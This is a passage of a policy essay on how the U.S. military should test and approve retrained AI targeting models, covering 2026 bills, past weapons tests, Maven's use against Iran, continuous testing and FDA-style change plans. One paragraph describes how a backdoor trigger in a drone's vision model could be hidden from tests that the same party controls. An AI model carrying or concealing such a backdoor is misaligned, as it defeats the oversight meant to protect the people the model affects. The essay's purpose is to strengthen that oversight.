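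The bill also provides for a follow-on test of the whole system when changes to its "state transition matrix" require one. The matrix lists the modes a machine can be in, such as searching or attacking, and the moves it can make between them. Retraining can change which vehicles trigger a move between modes without changing the matrix.

Another provision of the bill requires tests to confirm that algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that the military can quickly correct unintended behavior through retraining. A veto could delay these corrections, so any serious proposal for one would need a fast route for fixes.

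The bill exempts some systems from both the under secretary's review and the Director's duties. These include human-supervised weapons that intercept incoming attacks or defend uncrewed vehicles, as well as mines, unarmed platforms and non-lethal cyber tools. The bill also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This could exclude software that ranks targets for a commander but fires nothing, although a bad update to that software might do as much harm as a bad update to a drone. The bill would probably still cover the brigade's armed drone unless the Army classed it as a manually guided munition.

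The last exemption concerns weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary may exempt such a weapon after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, but must first notify the congressional defense committees. Any one of those committees can block the exemption by objecting within 30 days, a power the bill does not give the testers.

### Rival bills

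U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is structured more like a veto. It would bar the Pentagon from deploying a "high-consequence" AI application until a senior official had determined in writing that it met a list of requirements. That official would have to rank at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. High-consequence applications include software that recommends targets for lethal operations, so the bill would clearly cover the brigade's drone.

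Gillibrand's list includes realistic operational testing, but it requires only enough testing to assess the system, not that the system pass. The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons unless Congress approved them by name. For the weapons it still allows, the Secretary would have to certify compliance to Congress 30 days before fielding and report any "substantial modification" to the algorithms since an earlier certification. The senior official would approve an application, and the bill leaves unclear whether a retrained model counts as a new application.

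The table compares the two bills with Directive 3000.09.

| Measure | Approval before fielding | Director's role | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials, for most autonomous weapons | Approves test plans for weapons under oversight | New review if the change falls outside the earlier approval |
| Coons-Reed bill | Under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman | Must ensure that the system works; can direct tests after changes | New verification after three years, or sooner if the model is not a "substantially similar variant" |
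| Gillibrand bill | One senior official, in writing | None specified | No specific rule for a new approval |

Other bills focus on the people who use the weapons or command those users. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) places its duties on the Secretary of Defense and the service secretaries, and would require rules for a clear chain of command. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* deals with human judgment in the use of force. Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, proposed in the House in July, would set rules on human command responsibility.

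### The Senate committee's version

The Coons-Reed bill's best chance of becoming law is through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy each year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its fiscal 2027 draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on June 10, 2026. The draft has a section with the same title as the main part of the Coons-Reed bill.

The committee's text largely follows that bill, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text would put the directive's existing review process into law and give the Director the same duty to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions. The association also reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

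The committee also borrowed from Kelly's bill. Its text specifies what human control requires, including ways for operators to intervene and stop the system, and records of how it selected targets. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If units reported version 8's false alarms there, testers would have better grounds for objecting to version 9, but the Army would already have used version 8.

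Another section of the committee's draft bears on the control argument because it would require large AI contractors to notify the Secretary within 72 hours of learning of an acute national security risk. Such risks include sabotage of a model or tampering with the way the contractors update it. The Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The Director's office is not among the Pentagon offices that must receive the warning, though the Secretary may add others. The section applies to contracts worth at least $100 million and to companies that spend heavily on AI research or use such a company's models, so a small drone contractor might never have to report.

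Section titles in the House Armed Services Committee's early draft, the *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, include an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" and an update of policy on autonomous systems. The first title suggests that House members were at least as interested in releasing models faster as in adding checks.

The authorization act appears not to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A Senate vote to open the way to debate had failed on July 14, with 50 in favor and 46 against. The latest Senate action listed in LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) is another motion to take up the bill, on July 27.

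On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include AI safeguards in the act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). The two chambers have to agree on a single text before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, or the Coons-Reed provisions will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

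## The case for testers who report and officials who decide

Even the strictest of the 2026 bills leaves the fielding decision to a senior official rather than a tester. This keeps the division of labor that Congress chose in 1983, in which testers find out what a weapon does in realistic conditions and officials who answer to the President and Congress decide whether to field it despite any shortcomings.

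The complaint in 1983 was largely about missing information. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, testimony supporting the bill that created the Director's office, expressed concern that officials gave test results too little weight because of a program's priority, the military threat and special interests. The data sheets that the Pentagon sent to Congress left out test results and known weaknesses.

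Senator William Roth, who helped write the law, blamed the momentum that builds behind a weapon once people's reputations depend on it. In a hearing statement reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), he still saw benefits in moving fast, "as long as we have an independent check". In *Operational Test and Evaluation* (1995), Senator Pryor, who also helped write the law, described an office that "oversees, evaluates, and reports".

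### Who pays for a refusal

Suppose testers find that version 8 of the drone's model spots 80 percent of the launchers under snowy netting, up from 30 percent for version 7, but labels one logging truck in 20 as a launcher. If the front is quiet, the Army should probably wait for a better model. If launchers are hitting a town every night, and a second drone can check each target before a strike, the Army should probably field version 8 at once. The test result is the same in both situations, but missed launchers kill more people in the second, and testers do not answer for those deaths.

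In the Washington Examiner's *They Only Say No*, Thomas Donnelly of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the existing office "the ultimate in unaccountable bureaucracy", with no responsibility for fielding anything or for the consequences of lost time. Donnelly thought the office was a mistake from the start, so he is not neutral, but his criticism would apply more strongly to testers who had a veto. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a study of 13 weapons programs that was much more favorable to the office, also noted that acquisition officials have to balance performance, cost and schedule, while the office's Director is concerned with testing performance.

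The Director is formally accountable, as a Senate-confirmed appointee like an under secretary, but nobody judges the Director by whether a brigade found the launchers that were firing at it. If Congress made testers answer for delays too, they would feel the same pressure as the program manager, and there would be less reason to require their approval.

Officials who decide can also limit how troops use a weapon. GAO's study describes how the Air Force wanted to put off a test of dropping a large force of paratroopers from the C-17 transport aircraft until after the decision on full production. The Director insisted on the test, which confirmed that turbulence behind aircraft flying in close formation could make parachutes collapse. The Pentagon approved full production anyway, but the Army had still not allowed mass drops from close formation when GAO reported. The aircraft had to fly five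 and a half minutes apart, so a drop the Army wanted to finish in about 30 minutes took two and a half hours.

A veto might have kept a useful cargo aircraft out of full production because of one mission. But a tester with a veto could also approve the aircraft with conditions, such as a ban on close formation. Who should set those conditions depends partly on military need, which the commander usually knows better than the tester.

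### Shared blame and political pressure

If the program manager and the testers must both approve version 8, each can blame the other after a bad strike. The manager can point to the testers' signature, and the testers can reply that they approved the model only for the conditions they tested. Developers might check their own work less carefully if they expect testers to catch the mistakes. If the testers reject version 8 and a launcher that version 7 missed then kills soldiers, the commander can say that someone else made the decision.

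A single deciding official and a written warning leave less room for this, because Congress can ask the official what the testers reported and why the Army went ahead. That helps only if somebody does ask and the official cares about the answer. It gives little protection when the official is the one at fault. A private warning achieves nothing, for example, if the leader who receives it wants version 9 to ignore certain vehicles for an improper reason.

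A veto would also put testers under more pressure. If a program office needs a tester's signature, it has to persuade, outlast or replace a tester who refuses, whereas it can simply ignore an adviser. Testers who know that a refusal will start a fight may call a serious fault a "limitation" and sign. Testers who only advise can describe the fault plainly because their report doesn't by itself stop the model from being fielded.

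The office has attracted plenty of hostility even without a veto. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 1993 that the office was impeding acquisition reform, and in 1994 the department proposed reducing its authority, by GAO's account. In 1995 the House National Security Committee recommended repealing the law behind the office. Pryor and Roth sponsored a resolution to defend it, which the Senate passed unanimously, and the law survived. Someone who opposes a veto can say that a more powerful office would have made more enemies, but limiting the office to reporting did not prevent these attacks on it.

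Former Directors have been wary of a larger formal role, though on a different question. At a February 2009 workshop, a moderator asked three former Directors and the incumbent whether the office should have a more formal part in deciding how to absorb coming budget cuts. Seglie's *DOT&E Leaders Speak Out About Past and Future Challenges and Priorities* reports that none saw this as a clear way ahead. One danger was that program offices would be less willing to involve testers early, when faults are easier to fix. A veto over retrained models could have the same effect, because a contractor might show an early version freely to an adviser but hide its weaknesses from someone who could block it.

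### How a report can change a decision

William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, called the test office "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). If a service tests badly, the office tells Congress, the press covers the annual report, and legislators who control funding start asking questions. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in the same article that Congress saw the office as an "honest broker", although he found it burdensome. This works only if officials expect the questions and fix faults before anyone asks.

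The reports also help the military services' own testers. Staff at the service test agencies told GAO that they could more easily take positions unpopular with the acquisition community when the Director's office separately backed them.

J. Michael Gilmore, who became Director in 2009, promised to make sure that civilian and military leaders knew the test results "so that they can make informed decisions". Nextgov's *Reality Check* (2011) recounts that Gilmore, who had no veto, told a House hearing that the Pentagon often acted like the "Department of Wishful Thinking" when it bought new gear. Amy Henninger, the present Director, took a similar view in her answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee. If officials wanted to proceed despite bad results, she said, she would first make sure that senior leaders understood the consequences for the mission, and then inform Congress if the disagreement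 continued.

DOT&E has had less influence than LaPlante's hammer suggests. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) found that the office had some effect on testing in its early years but "minimal impact on major production decisions". In fiscal year 2004, DOT&E reported on 14 systems before full production and judged two ineffective and seven unsuitable. In its report for that year, it complained that more unsuitable systems were reaching the field. The four Directors at the 2009 workshop largely agreed that their reports had less influence than they could have had. They thought small meetings with senior officials often worked better.

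### Three adverse reports

In the M1A2 tank's first operational test, in 1993, the turret moved without a command, the machine gun fired by accident and hot surfaces caused burns. The Director told Congress that the tank was unsuitable, but the Pentagon approved full production anyway. However, in a letter accompanying the Director's report, the Secretary of Defense required another test, which the Army considered unnecessary. When the turret problem appeared again in 1995, the testers halted the test. The Army changed the design, and when testing resumed in July 1996, the safety faults were gone.

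GAO's account of the tank supports both sides. The Director got the faults fixed without a veto, but needed the Secretary's backing, and the repair came about three years after the first test. If the Director had held a veto, the Army would have had to fix the turret before full production.

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a Microsoft headset that overlays digital information on what a soldier sees. In June 2022, soldiers wore it on two 72-hour missions at Fort Bragg. DOT&E described the test as adequate for judging the headset's operational performance and whether soldiers accepted it. Task & Purpose wrote that the findings suggested the headset made soldiers worse at their jobs. According to a later DOT&E report, the office did not formally rate the headset ineffective, because the sets tested did not represent the production version. Nickolas Guertin, then DOT&E's director,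 recommended improvements before the Army deployed it widely.

That December, Congress's final defense spending bill cut $360 million from the planned purchase and moved $40 million into developing a better version, Defense Daily reported. The U.S. Army said it had begun accepting 5,000 of the original sets but planned to send them to training and doctrine units.

The Director's report appears to have led Congress to cut the funding, but the dates make this less certain. A House panel had already proposed cutting the request by $400 million in July, three months before the report came out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft AI Project Fails to Impress, Army Goggles' Future Dim* (2022). The two changes in the final bill add up to the same amount, so the report may have confirmed what legislators already intended. Congress had also made some funding depend on testing before the report,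 withholding much of the purchase money until the Army completed operational tests, as Inside Defense reported.

In 2001 the Director's office judged the Predator surveillance drone "not operationally effective or suitable". It located targets poorly, its communications were unreliable, and crews could not launch it in rain, snow or fog. After the September 11 attacks, Central Command sent several Predator teams to Central Asia anyway. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) reports that the teams sent live video straight to the crews of AC-130 gunships, who could study a target before they arrived. An Air Force general who had read the test report said the drone was "working well with us".

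At least three Predators crashed in the Afghan campaign, two of them because ice formed on the wings. The testers had been right about the weather, and users learned to fly the aircraft only in perfect conditions, according to AccessWDUN. Even so, commanders were probably right to use it. A testers' veto, unless waived, would have denied them a valuable source of intelligence.

The Predator may be the best example in the record for opponents of a veto, but it is a weaker guide to version 8. A Predator that iced up cost the Air Force about $2.5 million and had no pilot aboard. A false label on a logging truck could kill the driver, who has no say in whether the risk is worth taking.

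The Javelin anti-tank missile is closer to a retrained model because the Army had made more than 50 design changes since the missile's first operational test. The Army argued that technical tests were enough and planned no further operational test until after full production had begun, but the Director insisted on one beforehand. Soldiers carried the missiles a realistic distance before firing them, and some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a faulty wiring harness, which the Army redesigned. GAO credits the Director's office with the discovery. But the office had used its authority over test plans, which is a stronger power than reporting, and the Director has no such authority over routine model releases.

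### Reporting on a model that changes every month

Testers' warnings can affect a decision only if officials receive them before deciding. The Air Force was already using the MQ-9 Reaper, a larger armed drone, in combat while the Director's office was analyzing its operational test, according to DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper Hunter Killer Armed Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*. The office sent its report to Congress in March 2009. The report was favorable about the Reaper's ability to strike targets, but an unfavorable one would also have come too late to affect the decision to start using the drone in combat.

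Testers also have to record a fault before an official can weigh it. Because of staff cuts, some weapons have reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls", according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

Publishing the testers' findings is harder. The Army marked the report on the goggles to prevent public distribution, and the findings came out because Bloomberg News obtained a summary (Stars and Stripes, 2022). In July 2026 the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). Secrecy can be justified, since an enemy who read that version 8 misses launchers under a certain kind of netting would know which netting to buy. Congress could receive that detail in a classified report, while the public learned whether the testers had objected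 and whether officials had overruled them.

An annual report may first mention a model more than a year after its release, which is far too late if the contractor replaces the model every month. The goggles had a milder form of this problem. One January report described an early prototype tested in October and November 2019, and the Army told Janes that it had already fixed most of the faults or would do so before fielding.

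A report at the end of each test would be better. The Army testers' seven-day briefings could fit a monthly release schedule, though their 60-day evaluations could not. Reporting on each new version has a precedent in missile defense, which the Pentagon developed in successive "blocks" in the early 2000s. According to a DOT&E report, the Director planned to assess each block before officials decided whether to buy or field it. A retrained model would need the same sequence on a much smaller scale. The testers could send the deciding official one page on what improved, what got worse and what they had not tried. They could reserve immediate notice to Congress for cases where the official overruled an objection.

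Congress would still struggle to act on the notice. The spending bill came six months after the goggles' test, and after a similar delay version 8 would be out of use. Legislators can cut next year's money for the drone, but version 8 has no budget line of its own. Usually only the official about to release the model can act on the testers' warning in time, and that official may have the strongest reasons to go ahead.

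## The case for continuous testing without a separate approval

A separate round of testing before each release delays it, even when the testers only report to the official who decides. Some people would remove that delay because they think the military loses more by waiting than by fielding flawed models. Others would remove it because they think a final check is a poor way to find flaws, and that developers and testers should test every version throughout its development and use. Only the argument for continuous testing depends on the tests being good.

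### Speed before assurance

In a January 9 memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders and senior officials that military AI is a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not say how far a model's behavior could stray from its developers' intentions before the risk became too great.

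Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Those 30 days have to cover both installation and testing, so testers would get only part of them unless the vendor gave them early access. The deadline applies to publicly released models, so it would not cover the drone contractor's custom model, but the instruction to put speed first would still apply to it.

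Hegseth also mentioned testing when he called for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, security authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he more likely meant that testing rules are blockers than that something is blocking the testers. A new board can waive any of these rules that Congress has not put into law.

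The AI office must measure how quickly its priority projects deploy models, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Project funding will depend largely on use and mission effect. None of these measures counts errors directly. A bad enough model should eventually score poorly on mission effect, but a project leader who holds back a flawed model for three weeks immediately looks worse on speed.

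The memorandum has a serious argument behind it, which is that waiting for approval can use up most of a retrained model's useful life. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every six weeks and the contractor needs two weeks to retrain the drone's model. If the brigade gets the retrained model at once, the model is useful for four weeks before the camouflage changes again. If approval takes three weeks, it is useful for one. Soldiers would also report no faults during those three weeks, because they would not be using the model.

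The strength of this argument depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A chatbot that misreads a supply record may waste an hour of a clerk's time, but if a target-recognition model misidentifies a truck, the driver may be killed. The memorandum covers both chatbots for three million personnel and AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk for any of these uses.

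### Maven in the Iran campaign

Supporters of faster fielding can point to the use of Maven Smart System in the campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Maven, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, gathers drone video, satellite pictures and other intelligence on a single map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target. An operator can select one, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. When the campaign began, Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model.

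CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the total as 13,000 targets in 38 days in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The saving in labor may be more striking, since in exercises in 2023 and 2024 an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000.

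It is less clear how much of the work the language model did. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the military used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven with Claude "suggested hundreds of targets". The CSIS wording, that Maven helped with the strikes, is the safest.

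All these figures measure the volume of strikes rather than their accuracy. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard base, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The reported cause was outdated intelligence rather than a faulty model, so testing the model alone would probably not have prevented the strike. An operational test of the whole system might have shown whether people working at that pace notice outdated records.

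Maven is also a poor example of the 30-day rule. The Pentagon started the project in 2017, and soldiers had used the system in repeated exercises before the war. Its success is good evidence for having AI in service, and perhaps for trying it out with users over several years, but it is little evidence for replacing models within a month. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 and wanted other companies' models, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said he could not easily turn on a few others, because classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". That work would limit how fast models could be replaced even without testing.

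### Testing every version

The argument about method predates the current wave of AI. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, published a study of military software titled *Software Is Never Done*. It treated the speed of the development cycle as the most important thing to manage and recommended a separate route for buying software, which the Pentagon set up the following year.

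If software is never done, there is no finished product for a final test to examine. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies this to machine learning and concludes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". Testers can fly an aircraft at two speeds and infer fairly safely how it will behave at the speeds in between, but they cannot do this with many AI models, because a small change in a picture can cause a large change in the answer. They have to try far more cases, search deliberately for the worst ones, and repeat this after each retraining, which only automated tests can do quickly enough.

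A late test can also find a fault that began with an early choice. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose maker earns its bonus for catching attacks. The maker penalizes missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector raises constant false alarms, and troops cannot use it. A tester who reads the contract at the start can point out the problem with the bonus before training begins.

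Leading companies already develop complicated products this way, according to a December 2025 GAO review that compared their practices with the Pentagon's test policies. They involve testers from the beginning, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. They also use digital twins, detailed computer models of a particular product. GAO found parts of this approach in the Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases, but very little in the rules for the two routes that account for most weapons spending.

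Officials from nearly half of the eight programs GAO examined said they had not asked testers for input when they drew up their acquisition strategies. Air Force testers described cases in which getting data and models from a contractor took an extra year of negotiation. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had historically waited for a signed final report before sharing findings, so developers kept working without knowing about the faults.

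Neither GAO nor the guidebook concludes that continuous testing should replace a separate approval. None of GAO's 13 recommendations concerns who may approve or stop a release. The guidebook keeps operational testing, safety certificates for soldiers who take part in tests, and the review of autonomous weapons before fielding. It is also only guidance, and the Pentagon's developmental test office says on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that formally approved policy is "not yet available".

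### Version 8 in a continuous pipeline

With the guidebook's methods, the Army and the contractor might handle the drone's retrained model as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. When the brigade reports missed launchers, an Army tester who works with the contractor's team looks at the plan to retrain on 6,000 images. Hardly any of them show logging trucks, so the tester asks the brigade for more. Some of the new pictures go to the contractor, and the testers keep others to themselves.
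2. The contractor trains version 8 before the truck pictures arrive. That night a computer runs versions 7 and 8 on the old desert pictures, the new winter ones and the testers' hidden set, which includes 400 logging trucks under snow. Version 7 calls two of the trucks launchers and version 8 calls 20 of them launchers. The limit is four, so the computer rejects version 8.
3. The computer also darkens, blurs and tilts thousands of unlabeled pictures and checks whether the model's answers change. A tilted truck is still a truck, so a changed answer shows a fault even when nobody has recorded what the vehicle is.
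4. The contractor adds the truck pictures and trains again. The new version, 8.1, makes three mistakes on the 400 trucks and still finds the launchers. The contractor compresses it for the drone's small processor and the computer repeats the tests, in case compression has changed the answers.
5. Soldiers fly version 8.1 alongside version 7 for a day, over snow and with the radio jammed. One platoon then takes it into operations while the rest of the brigade waits.
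6. Software on the drones compares what the cameras see with the training pictures and warns the operators when the two differ too much. Soldiers report wrong labels. If they confirm more than an agreed number in a day, the platoon goes back to version 7, which is still on the drones.
7. The reports and the new pictures go into the tests for version 9.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI already calls for several of these steps, including automated regression tests and a way to return to an earlier version. In the second step, the contractor learns about the trucks overnight, sooner than it would from a report after a single check at the end.

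Monitoring a model in use can miss faults even when they occur. Suppose version 8.1 mistakes one logging truck in 100 for a launcher, and the platoon sees 60 trucks a day. The chance of no false alarms is 55 percent on the first day but only about 1.5 percent over a week, so the platoon will almost certainly encounter the fault. But it can count the error only if somebody finds out that the "launcher" was a truck. A soldier who believes the label and orders a strike may never learn the truth, and a launcher that the model misses goes unrecorded until it fires. Some faults would therefore be discovered only after armed drones had acted on them.

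The second step also complicates the claim that this pipeline has no gate, because the computer stopped version 8. It therefore matters who chose the limit of four and who can change it. A program manager who can raise the limit to 25 the next morning because the brigade is impatient still faces all the pressures that worry supporters of a veto. If only outside testers can change the limit, they hold something close to a veto, although they use it when they set the limit and not each time a version is ready.

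A pipeline that the developer controls protects even less against deliberate misuse. Someone who plants a backdoor such as the painted mark and also controls the tests can leave the mark out of the test pictures, and the model will pass every automated check.

### Barriers removed before the replacement was ready

Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. But they criticize the Pentagon for removing them without building the capacity to evaluate what it then let through.

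Kane and Chaudhry point to two developments in 2026. Hegseth's memorandum gave seven priority projects six months to show users a first result. The department missed that July deadline, they write, and by mid-August had not said where the projects stood. On May 1, the department had also raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, equipment or legal support. If each of the eight released a new model every two months, evaluators would face 48 models a year, nearly one a week, each with a 30-day deadline.

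Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hasty release can defeat its own purpose, because operators who discover a model's faults for themselves stop trusting it and work around it. Operators may also trust a model too much, since a language model can present a bad recommendation in fluent prose with exact coordinates. Use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89 percent from one month to the next during the Iran campaign, according to Pentagon figures reported by Breaking Defense, so distrust was evidently not keeping people away. Excessive trust looks like the more urgent worry with that system.

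They also disagree with the memorandum about which military gains the advantage. They think it is the one that spreads a technology most widely through its forces, rather than the one that gets the newest model first. If so, a brigade might gain more from a year-old model that its soldiers understand than from a new one every month.

This criticism weakens the case for continuous testing more than the case for speed. Hegseth openly accepted more risk, so a shortage of evaluators does not contradict his position. But a testing pipeline needs people to collect the hidden pictures, write the tests and read the soldiers' reports, and without them it amounts to releasing models untested. According to the guidebook, test teams that normally shrink after a weapon enters service will have to stay, and repeated testing will probably raise costs and lengthen schedules. Air Force and Navy officials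 told GAO that testers depend on individual programs for money to invest in digital tools. A second approver would need much the same people and equipment, so giving testers a veto would not solve the shortage either.

### Whether a tester inside the team can stay independent

The tester in the drone example helped choose the training pictures, so if they later judge the model, they are partly judging their own advice. A tester who has worked beside the developers for months, toward the same deadline, may also find it harder to tell them that the model is not good enough.

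GAO recommends bringing testers in earlier but does not say how to protect them from this pressure. Its interviews show that testers outside the team also depend on the program. Army testers said they had to go through the program manager to get data. Navy testers said program managers had little incentive to contact them early, and many chose to delay testing while they dealt with other problems. A tester on the team may be less detached but will usually know more.

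The guidebook relies more on independent evidence than on separating testers from developers. It provides for independent test datasets, and testers are expected to insist on the authority to decide whether those datasets are fit for use. But the data scientists who prepare the training data are also expected to be heavily involved in testing it, "if not solely responsible" for doing so, and government testers are to do their own evaluation "in close consultation" with them.

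Hidden test data also lose their value with use. If the tester tells the contractor exactly which trucks version 8 got wrong, the contractor can fix those cases, and by version 20 the model may do well on the hidden pictures without being much better at recognizing trucks in general. The tester can slow this down by giving out only overall scores and replacing the pictures regularly. But then the developers get less of the detailed, rapid feedback that the tester joined the team to provide.

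The Army could divide the job between two people. One would work with the contractor every day and help improve the model. The other would hold the hidden pictures and set the limits, and the test agency would decide that person's pay and promotions. This would keep most of the speed and much of the independence, but it would not settle what happens when version 8 fails on the hidden pictures and the program manager wants to release it anyway.

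## Two alternatives: limits approved in advance, or a different approver

The drone's model gets a new version every two weeks, and the Army may not want to settle a disagreement between the testers and the program manager each time. The testers could instead approve a change plan in advance and sign off only on versions that fall outside it. Or the Army could keep a second approver for each release but give the job to someone other than the operational testers.

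### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Companies that make AI medical devices also want to retrain their models on new data. In the United States, they generally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress relaxed this rule in December 2022. The FDA can now approve a plan for future changes when it approves the device, and the company needs no further permission for changes that follow the plan.

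The FDA calls this a *predetermined change control plan*. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 version, which explains them in detail.

The company first describes the changes it plans to make, how often it expects to make them, and whether people or software will install them. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the company can test.

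A test protocol then sets out how the company will collect data and retrain, test and install the model, with the pass marks fixed beforehand. The company should keep test data separate from training data and compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Without the comparison to the original, a model allowed to lose one percentage point per version could lose ten points over ten versions. If a version misses a pass mark, the company records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

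Finally, the company writes an impact assessment, in which it weighs the benefits and risks of each change and examines how the changes affect one another and what they would do together.

The guidance includes hypothetical examples of changes inside and outside a plan, and most have a close parallel in the drone case.

| FDA's example | Inside the plan? | Drone parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a hospital monitor to give fewer false alarms while it still detects nearly as many emergencies | Yes | Retrain on more pictures of logging trucks |
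| Run skin-lesion software on new phones whose cameras meet a stated specification | Yes | Fit a replacement camera of the same quality |
| Use a heat-sensing camera instead | No | The same change |
| Claim that the monitor can also predict emergencies before they begin | No | Claim that the model can also tell loaded launchers from empty ones |
| Let patients use the skin-lesion software without a clinician | No | Let the drone strike without a soldier's decision |

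A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the company made it. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol, so the plan no longer covers the change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a plan does not give "blanket permission" for "unrestricted model replacement", so a military vendor could not expect a plan to cover swapping one model for another.

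At least one company has released a retrained model this way. Its software, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company checked that the new version did not do worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. This last check matters for the drone too, because version 8's better overall score hid its trouble with trucks under snow.

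Few medical device companies have adopted predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers think there are barriers not yet identified. One may be that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI devices. So there is little experience of how these plans work over many rounds of retraining.

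An FDA plan also depends on a veto. The FDA can keep a new device off the market, and a company usually has to apply again to make a significant change outside its plan. If the company departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can go to court to seize it. With a change plan for the drone, the testers would no longer have to sign off on most changes, but somebody would still need the power to refuse changes the plan didn't cover.

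### A change plan for the drone

Suppose version 7 passes its operational test in the summer and the Army's testers then approve the following limits. The numbers are invented.

- The camera, processor and airframe stay the same, and a soldier still decides on every strike.
- The contractor retrains the existing model and does not replace it with another.
- The model keeps its three labels (tank, missile launcher and truck), with the same definitions.
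- The contractor may retrain for new terrain or weather only if the testers already hold 400 hidden pictures of each kind of vehicle in those conditions.
- On the hidden pictures, accuracy falls by no more than two percentage points in any category, compared with version 7 and with the latest release. A category is one kind of vehicle in one setting, such as trucks under snow.
- The model labels no more than 1 percent of the trucks in any setting as launchers.

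The drones load a model only if the testers' computer has signed the file, and the computer signs only models that pass every test. If a model fails any test, the release halts automatically and the brigade keeps its current version.

Under this plan, the computer would still reject version 8 for mislabeling trucks under snow. It would accept the corrected version 8.1 without a tester's signature if the model's other scores held up. If version 9 added a fourth label for radar vehicles, the contractor would have to go back to the testers.

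The Pentagon's manual on testing AI also lets a program decide in advance which changes matter, but the program manager lists the changes that trigger a new test. Under the change plan, the testers agree to a list of changes, and any change not on it needs their approval.

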